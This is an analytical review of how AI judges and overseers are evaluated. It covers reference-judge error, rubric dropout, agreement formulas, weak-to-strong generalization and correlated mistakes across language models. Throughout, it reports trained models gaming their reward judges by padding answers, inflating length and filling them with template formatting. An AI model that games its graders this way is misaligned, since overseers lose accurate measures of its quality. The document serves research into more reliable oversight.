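The panel members score between 79.4 and 81.3, which the researchers place within the range of agreement between human experts. That range is wide. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured 81.3 between pairs of experts grading answers about law and finance, while *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) obtained 68.1 for physicians grading health answers. Neither figure measures how well Mahmoud's own experts would have agreed with each other on the same answers.

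More awkwardly, GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts about as well as the panel does, and slightly better than GPT-5.4. The expert labels therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B has given. (In another 2026 study, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-120B is itself the stronger outside grader that scores the trained models.)

The panel does have one advantage that the table can't show, which is that the overseen model never trained against it. The model did train against GPT-OSS-120B, so it could have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. A reference no more accurate than the training judge can still expose such exploitation if the two have different weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues say they do not rule out failures that the panel shares with the training judges. Both training judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4.

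The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges. Medical answers in the main experiment grew to 2.8 to 4.1 times their original length, and the panel may be less reliable on these longer answers. The researchers acknowledge that their check tested how well the panel grades in general, not how well it graded the answers in the experiment.

### Who graded the outside check?

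Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The researchers report this drop as 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% when calculated from the scores they list. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

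GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded these answers using the physicians' criteria. No physician graded them, although the paper calls HealthBench "physician-graded". The check does use different questions, human-written rubrics and a grader from outside the panel. But a mistake common to OpenAI's models, or to language models generally, could affect it as much as it affects the main experiment.

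This arrangement is common with HealthBench. Agnoli and colleagues used the same grader, GPT-4.1, to score Google's AI-generated search summaries because they had 41,180 criteria to check and no coders with clinical training. On a sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, they found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (70.7 against 68.1). This is decent support for using GPT-4.1 to grade ordinary answers, but it isn't equivalent to having a doctor read the search summaries themselves.

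Another of Mahmoud's checks provides the best evidence in the study that the weak judge's later gains did not reflect real improvement, because it doesn't rely on any judge. The researchers gave the trained model the rubric in its instructions and collected its answers. They then calculated how likely the same model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and with the weak judge both peaks came in the middle of training.

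It still takes the rubric for granted, however, as does the exploitation rate.

### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the panel of three models to compare answers from before and after training in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

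For the second comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities and gave it an overall score. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and the overall score by 1.02. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight is for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can therefore earn most of the credit by adding material, even if the judge applies the rubrics perfectly.

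The comparison without the rubric isn't neutral either. Its judges have instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical questions, but they also describe the expected difference between the two models, so they may account for some of the reversal.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors. Excluding ties, the panel's majority preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when judging with the rubric, and the untrained model on 57% when judging without it.

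So a researcher could truthfully report that the training was beneficial by the verdicts of three frontier models, or that it was harmful by the verdicts of the same three. The standard depends on the instructions given to the models in the expert tier as well as on which models they are. A human expert could also give contradictory verdicts with and without a checklist, but the researchers could then ask which answer the expert would give a patient. Nobody asked a physician that here. The macro-F1 figures cover the marking of individual criteria, so they support the panel's verdict with the rubric better than its verdict without it, even though the verdict without the rubric is closer to what a patient would care about.

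### One gold judge and a cheaper remedy

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a single frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reference, or "gold", judge. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to questions outside the training set.

Yang and colleagues use two judges to save money. They list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $0.60 per million written, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

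Suppose grading one answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The science set has 29,418 questions, each with 16 answers to grade, so one pass through it would cost about $500 with GPT-4o-mini and $11,300 with Claude. A panel of three models at Claude's price would cost about $34,000. Using Claude only for the periodic tests, with 703 science questions every 20 steps for 600 steps, would cost about $500.

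A more expensive model isn't always a better reference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five AI judges with human preferences between chatbot answers. With the same prompting method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time at about $0.015. The difference is well within the margin of error. But marking medical criteria is harder than judging everyday chat, so a more expensive model may help more there.

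In Yang's medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the scores widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models.

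Their remedy, rubric dropout, hides a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model might learn, for example, to open every answer with a summary because one criterion rewards good organisation. If that criterion counts only half the time, the summary raises the score less reliably. All 16 answers to a question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

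Hiding about half the criteria (dropout) raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed on medical questions and rose by about two points on science questions. Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped the medical run without dropout at its peak would have had a slightly better model than the average late one with dropout, but would have needed the gold judge to know when to stop.

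The medical gain may also be noise. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half the criteria hidden, whose two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The main results table uses the 26.2% run. The three-point difference between two runs with the same settings is larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's medical gain. The seven-point gain on science questions is less likely to be noise, though it also comes from a single pair of runs.

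Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the largest gain comes from the medical setting, where they repeated the runs. They calculated that gain from the later run of each method, and ordinary dropout did better by about a point in the earlier runs.

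### Could the gold judge be the one that is wrong?

Yang and colleagues accept that Claude's score is not ground truth. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce what they observed. Write $Q$ for the true quality of the answers at some point in training, and suppose each judge's score is off by a constant:

$$P = Q + b_P \qquad G = Q + b_G$$

$P$ is the cheap judge's score and $G$ is the gold score. As quality changes, both scores move by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at $b_P - b_G$ and one score can't fall while the other rises. The researchers therefore ignore the size of the gap and treat its growth as the sign that the model is exploiting the cheap judge.

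The algebra is right, but it assumes that the bias shifts every answer's score equally. Most suspected biases of language-model judges depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, model a judge's score as true quality plus a bias that depends on the answer and grows as training exploits it.

Imagine a gold judge that deducts two points for every 100 words and a cheap judge that adds one. Neither rule ever changes. The answers get longer during training, and their true quality stays at 60:

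| Training step | Words | True quality | Cheap judge | Gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 | 63 | 54 |
| 300 | 500 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| 600 | 800 | 60 | 68 | 44 |

The gold score falls by ten points and the cheap judge's score rises by five, although the answers are exactly as good as before. A fixed penalty for length is enough to make the curves diverge, because its effect on the score changes as the length of the answers changes.

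Yang and colleagues largely concede this. They write that their test alone cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the model, and that their claims would not hold under such a bias. As further evidence against it, they report that dropout's gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as comparing findings or noticing missing context, and that late answers from the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

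The first piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, since the gold judge decided which of those criteria the answers met. The second doesn't depend on the gold judge, because anyone can see the template in the answers. But every late science answer from the ordinary run also hit the length limit, so some of the 22-point fall could come from answers that stop before reaching the required content, which would be a real defect but a different one from empty formatting.

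Claude's known biases make the length explanation possible but not especially likely. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter of two answers when they had the same content and one was padded. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for length was −0.12, while the Gemini and Llama judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 also strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose (+0.68), which should have helped answers full of headers and lists. These figures come from an older Claude model comparing pairs of answers, so they are only a rough guide to how Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks criteria. A mild bias might account for the three-point decline on medical questions, but it would have to be very strong to account for the fall on science questions.

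An experiment that checked answers against a real answer key shows that this kind of divergence can occur without a biased reference. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a language model as a judge that could read the solution but had no answer key. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smallest model's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100%, but only 2% of the answers were correct.

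An answer key isn't affected by length or formatting, so the error in that experiment was clearly the judge's. This makes Yang's interpretation more plausible but doesn't test their gold judge. They collected no human judgments. Blind grading by physicians of medical answers from steps 240 and 600 would test the gold judge directly.

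## How do shared errors distort an overseer's score?

If a reference model like Yang's gold judge gets a case wrong, an overseer gains a point for making the same mistake and loses one for answering correctly. How much this distorts the overseer's score depends on how much its errors overlap with the reference model's.

### The agreement formula

Suppose an overseer and a reference model each accept or reject the same 1,000 answers. The reference is wrong on 100 of them and the overseer on 300, so the overseer's true accuracy is 70%. The researchers don't know these numbers and see only how often the two verdicts match.

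Write $r$ for the share of items the reference gets wrong, $o$ for the share the overseer gets wrong, and $c$ for the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones must be the same, so the verdicts match whenever both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on $1 - r - o + c$ of the items. (The $c$ goes back in because subtracting $r$ and $o$ removes the items in both groups twice.) The agreement rate is therefore

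$$A = (1 - r - o + c) + c = 1 - r - o + 2c$$

The true accuracy is $1 - o$, so the score exceeds it by

$$A - (1 - o) = 2c - r$$

An overseer is overrated exactly when it errs on more than half of the items that the reference gets wrong. Its mistakes on the other items don't distort anything, because there the reference marks them correctly. With $r = 0.10$ and $o = 0.30$, the same overseer can get quite different scores:

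| Overlap between the errors | $c$ | Measured score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Independent | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Half of the reference's errors | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All of the reference's errors | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Errors are independent if the overseer is as likely to be wrong on the items the reference gets wrong as on any others, which here means 30% of them. An overseer that does better than a coin toss is then always underrated, because it is wrong on fewer than half of those items. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* likewise reports that, for classifiers in general, independent errors usually lower the measured accuracy and strongly correlated errors raise it. According to the article, independence often can't be assumed, especially when the classifier and the reference are based on the same process.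 Two language models trained on much of the same text are an obvious case, and researchers have measured how strongly such models' errors correlate.

### A good overall score can hide the problem

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which 20% of people have the disease. The older test detects half of those people and gives no false positives. The new test detects 80% of them.

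If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured detection rate is its true rate, 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate rises to 96%, because the older test mostly finds patients who are easy for both tests to detect, and the patients it misses aren't counted as sick.

Overall accuracy moves the other way. The example's figures imply that the new test correctly clears 90% of healthy people, which gives it a true accuracy of 88%, but it agrees with the older test only about 85% of the time. The formula predicts this drop because the new test misses fewer than half (36%) of the patients that the older test misses.

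An overseer's job is often to catch bad answers. A lenient reference model could make the overseer look much better at this than it is, while the agreement rate would make it look slightly worse than it is. Researchers who report only the agreement rate would miss the larger distortion.

### More than two possible answers

On a multiple-choice question, the overseer and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. The reference then marks the overseer wrong, which is correct, so the item causes no distortion. Only two kinds of item do. Write $s$ for the share of shared errors, where both give the same wrong answer, and $g$ for the share where the overseer is right and the reference is wrong:

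$$A - (1 - o) = s - g$$

The overseer is overrated if it repeats the reference's wrong answers more often than it corrects them. With two options, $s = c$ and $g = r - c$, which gives the earlier formula.

With the same error rates, independent errors and four options per item, the overseer scores 64%, compared with 66% on yes/no items, if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On the 100 items that the reference gets wrong, the overseer is right on 70, matches the reference's mistake on 10 and makes a different mistake on 20. But some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. If the overseer and the reference choose the same wrong option whenever they both err, the score goes back to 66%.

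In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels, which required them to deal with shared errors. The basic method trains a second "check" model and counts every disagreement as a mistake by the classifier. The two models usually agree where the classifier is right, because they learned from the same data. But the check model can also make similar mistakes, which makes the estimated accuracy too high.

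One remedy is to use many check models and flag an item when too few of them agree with the classifier. Some check models can be wrong, because if their answers are scattered, few will match the classifier's mistake. Researchers then train new check models to disagree with the classifier on the flagged items, which helps expose more mistakes. On one set of wildlife photographs, this method reduced the error in the accuracy estimate by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. It would be hard to use with a frontier model as the reference, because most research teams can't retrain one.

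Chen and colleagues also mention another group's finding that the disagreement rate between two independently trained copies of a network can be a good estimate of its error rate. By the agreement formula, if two models have the same error rate on yes/no items, their disagreement rate equals that error rate only when they share exactly half of their errors.

### When the ranking flips

Most oversight experiments compare protocols, and researchers may hope that errors in the reference affect all of them equally. To some extent they do. If both protocols are scored on the same items with the same reference, $r$ cancels out of the comparison. The measured difference is the true difference plus twice the difference in $c$, so unequal overlap can reverse the ranking:

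| Protocol | True accuracy | $c$ | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The reference is wrong on 10% of items in both cases. Protocol B is three points better, but protocol A scores seven points higher because its overseers repeat nine-tenths of the reference's mistakes. This could happen if overseers under protocol A read explanations written by a model closely related to the reference, while those under protocol B looked things up themselves.

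A reference that is right more than half of the time can't reverse the order of two overseers if its errors are independent of theirs. Each overseer's score is then $r + (1 - 2r)$ times its true accuracy, where $r$ is the reference's error rate, so with $r = 0.10$ every difference shrinks by a fifth. But if one overseer shares more of the reference's errors than the other, a reference that is wrong on 10% of items can reverse a true difference of almost 20 points. By comparison, debate improved human judges' accuracy by about 16 points in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

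Knowing the reference's error rate is not enough to correct the score for shared errors. If the overseer's and the reference's errors were independent, a researcher could subtract $r$ from the score and divide by $1 - 2r$. This recovers the overseer's true accuracy of 0.70 from the 0.66 in the first table. But when the errors fully overlap, the same overseer scores 0.80, and the correction raises that to 0.875, which is further from the truth. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several published corrections on simulated medical data, and all of them performed poorly when the errors were dependent. Researchers can estimate the overlap from expert labels on some of the items.

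### Performance gap recovered

Shared errors affect a second common measure in a less obvious way. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much of a strong model's ability a weak supervisor can bring out. The experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples. It was the weak supervisor.
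2. A much larger model, the student, learned from the weak supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels. Its performance was the "strong ceiling".

The performance gap recovered (PGR) then measures the student's progress towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

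On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, training on weak labels without that term usually recovered only about 10%.

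The ceiling in this experiment is a model, but Burns and colleagues score all three models with the datasets' own labels. They point out that nobody will have such labels for tasks that models can do and humans can't evaluate. A team working on those tasks might be tempted to use the ceiling model's answers as the answer key, since they are the best available.

Suppose the true accuracies are 60% for the weak supervisor, 75% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, so the true PGR is 50%. Scored against its own answers, the ceiling gets 100%. On yes/no items, the other two scores depend on how many of the ceiling's errors each model shares:

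| Weak supervisor's errors | Student's errors | Weak score | Student score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the ceiling's | Independent of the ceiling's | 58% | 70% | 29% |
| Independent of the ceiling's | Include all of the ceiling's | 58% | 85% | 64% |
| Include all of the ceiling's | Include all of the ceiling's | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Include all of the ceiling's | Independent of the ceiling's | 70% | 70% | 0% |

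In the first row, the measured recovery drops by almost half even though no model copies another's mistakes. The ceiling no longer loses points for its own errors, while the other two lose points whenever they answer correctly where the ceiling is wrong. In the third row, all three scores rise by ten points, and the measured recovery happens to be right.

The second row is probably closest to a real experiment. The student and the ceiling start as the same pretrained model, so the same questions are likely to be difficult for both, and the weak supervisor has less in common with them. Full overlap is an extreme assumption, but the table suggests that a team using the ceiling's labels could easily overstate its success.

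The student also picks up errors from the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues report that after plain training, the agreement between the two is often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On the yes/no tasks, the agreement formula then implies that more than half of the student's errors are also the supervisor's. Using such a student as the reference for its own supervisor would therefore overrate the supervisor.

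Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they trained on the same labels. This is mildly encouraging for reference models that are much stronger than the overseer, but it doesn't help if the two share mistakes for reasons other than copying.

The study also includes a real case in which selecting by imperfect labels led to a less accurate model, although the labels came from a weaker model instead of a stronger one. As training continued, students began to fit the weak supervisor's errors, so the version that best matched its labels wasn't always the most accurate. On the language tasks, using the weak labels to decide when to stop training gave a PGR about 10 percentage points lower than using the correct labels.

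### An overseer who copies the assistant

The distortion is greatest when the reference model is the overseen model itself. Suppose that model answers 75% of yes/no questions correctly. An overseer who copies every answer matches the reference every time and scores 100%, though only 75% of those answers are correct. An overseer who answers every question correctly scores only 75%, because each correction of the model's mistakes counts as an error.

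A reference from the same model family as the assistant can share many of the assistant's errors, which raises the score of an overseer who simply copies the assistant. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the reference is right 90% of the time. The assistant makes all of the reference's mistakes plus some of its own, so it is right 75% of the time. An overseer who copies it agrees with the reference on 85% of questions and therefore scores 85%. Another overseer, who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, scores 74%. The second overseer is more accurate but scores 11 points lower.

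### Do overseers really defer?

*Confirmation bias* presents evidence that shared errors distort an overseer's score, starting with the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a model did better than either people or the model alone. The reanalysis suggests that, on the MMLU exam questions, these people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model, which is a simpler strategy than learning to spot the model's mistakes.

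A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Alone, the person knows 40 answers and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. The model scores 70, with 28 right among the 40 that the person knows and 42 among the other 60. Combining the person's 40 answers with the model's answers to the other 60 gives a score of 82. The 12-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the person knew and the model got wrong, so it will shrink as models learn more.

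The evidence for this strategy is indirect. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in MMLU conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. *Confirmation bias* also describes a replication with a stronger model, where the difference was larger (3.6 messages against 5.8). If participants had gained mainly by interrogating the model, longer conversations should arguably have helped.

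Another possible explanation is that hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the QuALITY reading questions, the number of messages made no difference. Participants there couldn't read the whole story in the time allowed, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The reanalysis therefore makes selective deferral plausible for MMLU but provides little evidence about the reading task, where the gains were also large.

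The two new experiments in *Confirmation bias* used questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which most participants knew little about. In the first, 192 people could question GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after the conversation. Their accuracy was 71%, significantly lower than if they had copied the model every time.

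Participants did move less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they weren't deferring blindly. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer had been wrong. The researchers read all 72 and found that in 20 the model had simply switched to arguing for the correct answer. Another 40 look much more like real oversight, because the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

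In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 to each of 48 questions, then had about 20 minutes per question to research it online. These answers were also right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74%, or 73% if they also received research suggestions from the model. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant, who couldn't settle a legal question, chose the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

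Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and the best of them got about 43 of the 48 questions right. If the researchers had used GPT-4's answers as the key, this person would have scored only 41 out of 48, or 85%, even if all five of their mistakes had been among GPT-4's twelve. Someone who copied every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 100%.

### An always-defer baseline

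*Confirmation bias* recommends testing whether a protocol does better than simply deferring to the model. The simplest control is an imaginary overseer who always gives the assistant's answer. It needs no participants, because its score is how often the assistant agrees with the reference. If the task is to accept or reject the assistant's answers, the imaginary overseer accepts all of them.

On questions with two options, this control also shows where an overseer's score comes from. Let $d$ be the always-defer score. Let $v_+$ be the share of items on which the overseer overrules the assistant and the reference agrees with the overseer, and let $v_-$ be the share on which the reference agrees with the assistant:

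$$A = d + v_+ - v_-$$

Suppose the assistant matches the reference on 80 of 100 questions and the overseer overrules it 20 times. If 12 of those changes replace a mismatch with the reference's answer and the other 8 replace an answer that already matched, the overseer scores 80 + 12 − 8 = 84. When the assistant matches the reference on a fraction $d$ of questions, overruling can raise the score by at most $1 - d$. If $d$ is close to 1, even perfect oversight barely raises the score, and the researchers need a different reference or harder questions.

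People can score near the baseline without deferring to the assistant. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73%, almost the same as those who did. The researchers therefore have to look at both the final score and how often people overruled the assistant.

A score above the baseline doesn't prove that people evaluated the assistant's answers, either, because they can also reach it by deferring to the assistant only when they are unsure of their own answers. Researchers can check for this with a second imaginary overseer, who keeps a participant's first answer if the participant was confident in it and otherwise takes the assistant's. They only need to record each participant's answer and confidence before the participant sees any help, as both new experiments did.

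To make deference useless, some experiments assign the assistant the wrong answer half of the time, so an overseer who always agrees with it scores 50%. This makes differences between protocols easier to detect, but it removes the situation *Confirmation bias* addresses, in which people trust a model because it is usually right. If a reference model decides which answer is wrong, its errors also affect which answer the assistant is assigned.

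Neither imaginary overseer can show whether the reference was right. Suppose the assistant and the reference make the same mistake on 10 of 100 questions, and an overseer corrects all 10 and copies the assistant on the other 90. The overseer's true accuracy is 10 points higher than that of an overseer who always defers, but the measured score is 10 points lower. An expert could discover this by checking only those 10 answers, since the overseer's other answers match the assistant's.

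## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can count shared errors directly when questions have an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one run by the AI company Hugging Face provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

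When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair's wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. If two models miss the same 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they make the same mistake on 6% of all questions.

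More accurate models matched more often. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models from different developers match 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a developer added 7 and sharing a base architecture added 8. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

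The researchers also used some strong models' answers as the answer key for scoring the others, as experiments with a reference model do. Each key gave scores that were too high to models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same developer, and scores that were too low to more accurate models. An overseer is normally weaker than the reference, so its score on questions like these would be too high.

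### Similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to correct for this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

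Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models would reach with the same accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. With $m$ options per question,

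$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)}{m - 1}$$

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged, was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

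A judge can give similar models higher scores even when style has no effect on its scoring, because it will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Choosing a reference from a different family than the overseer therefore removes only part of the problem.

Similarity is also a disadvantage in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. The stronger student models gained more from a weak supervisor whose mistakes differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. The students were also right on 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the "ceiling" model, trained on correct labels, got wrong. A team using the ceiling model as its reference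 would count those correct answers as mistakes.

In one comparison, 130 models were sorted into five bands by accuracy, and each was compared with models in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If this trend continues, reference models will share more errors with the systems they are supposed to check.

### Forecasts and rubrics

Multiple-choice exams are a narrow test, and two studies from 2026 looked at other kinds of judgment. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in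 training. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Real events settle these questions, so a faulty answer key is unlikely to explain the correlation. But some of the correlation arises because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of each other and of the events. If half of the events happen, the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.86. The comparison with humans is also limited, because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

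Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied the kind of marking that rubric-based training relies on. Their judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On ratings of chatbot replies, for instance, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. (This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

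A shared grading convention could produce this pattern. These four judges usually graded lower than people did. On essays by language learners, 36% of human raters' grades were at levels 4 and 5, compared with at most about 4% for each of the four judges and 11% for Decider, a second classifier in the study, made by the AI company Perplexity. The judges may have lacked guidance that the raters had, in which case better instructions would help more than a different model.

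Rao and Callison-Burch then checked whether the three language models repeated Jev's 84 most confident errors. The models did so in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from how often they made the same mistake on other items with the same criterion and label. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 95%. However, of the 72 errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so many of them may be defensible readings of an unclear case.

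### Current frontier judges

The most recent measurement on leading models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using models from different developers made little difference. Across the study's six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

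If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items. Each therefore repeats about 60% of the other's errors. By the agreement formula, scoring one against the other would give an accuracy of 93.5% instead of the true 92%.

By contrast, the errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier judges. The frontier judges were wrong on 11% of items on average, and the small models on 34%. An overseer from the weaker group would repeat about 43% of the reference's errors, and its score would be about 1.5 points too low. Kim and colleagues found that weaker models were overrated on Helm, so whether a weak overseer's score is too high or too low depends on the task and the models.

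The larger worry is that the reference and the overseen model may make the same mistakes, since both are likely to be strong models. Whenever they do, an overseer who defers to the overseen model is marked correct for accepting a wrong answer.

### Are these really the models' mistakes?

When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. This matters most for accurate models. Suppose two judges each independently misjudge 4% of yes/no items, and the key is wrong on 4%. Each judge then appears to err on nearly 8% of items, about as often as the frontier judges above, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.46.

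Errors in the answer key would also make the correlation between models' mistakes rise with accuracy, because real mistakes disappear as models improve but faulty labels remain. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues treat their benchmarks' keys as correct, so their studies can't separate this effect from real convergence. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of labels at random, the average correlation only moved from 0.21 to 0.23. But their ten judges were weaker and already wrong on 37% of items, so a few more bad labels could hardly matter, and we can infer little from the test about judges who are right 92% of the time.

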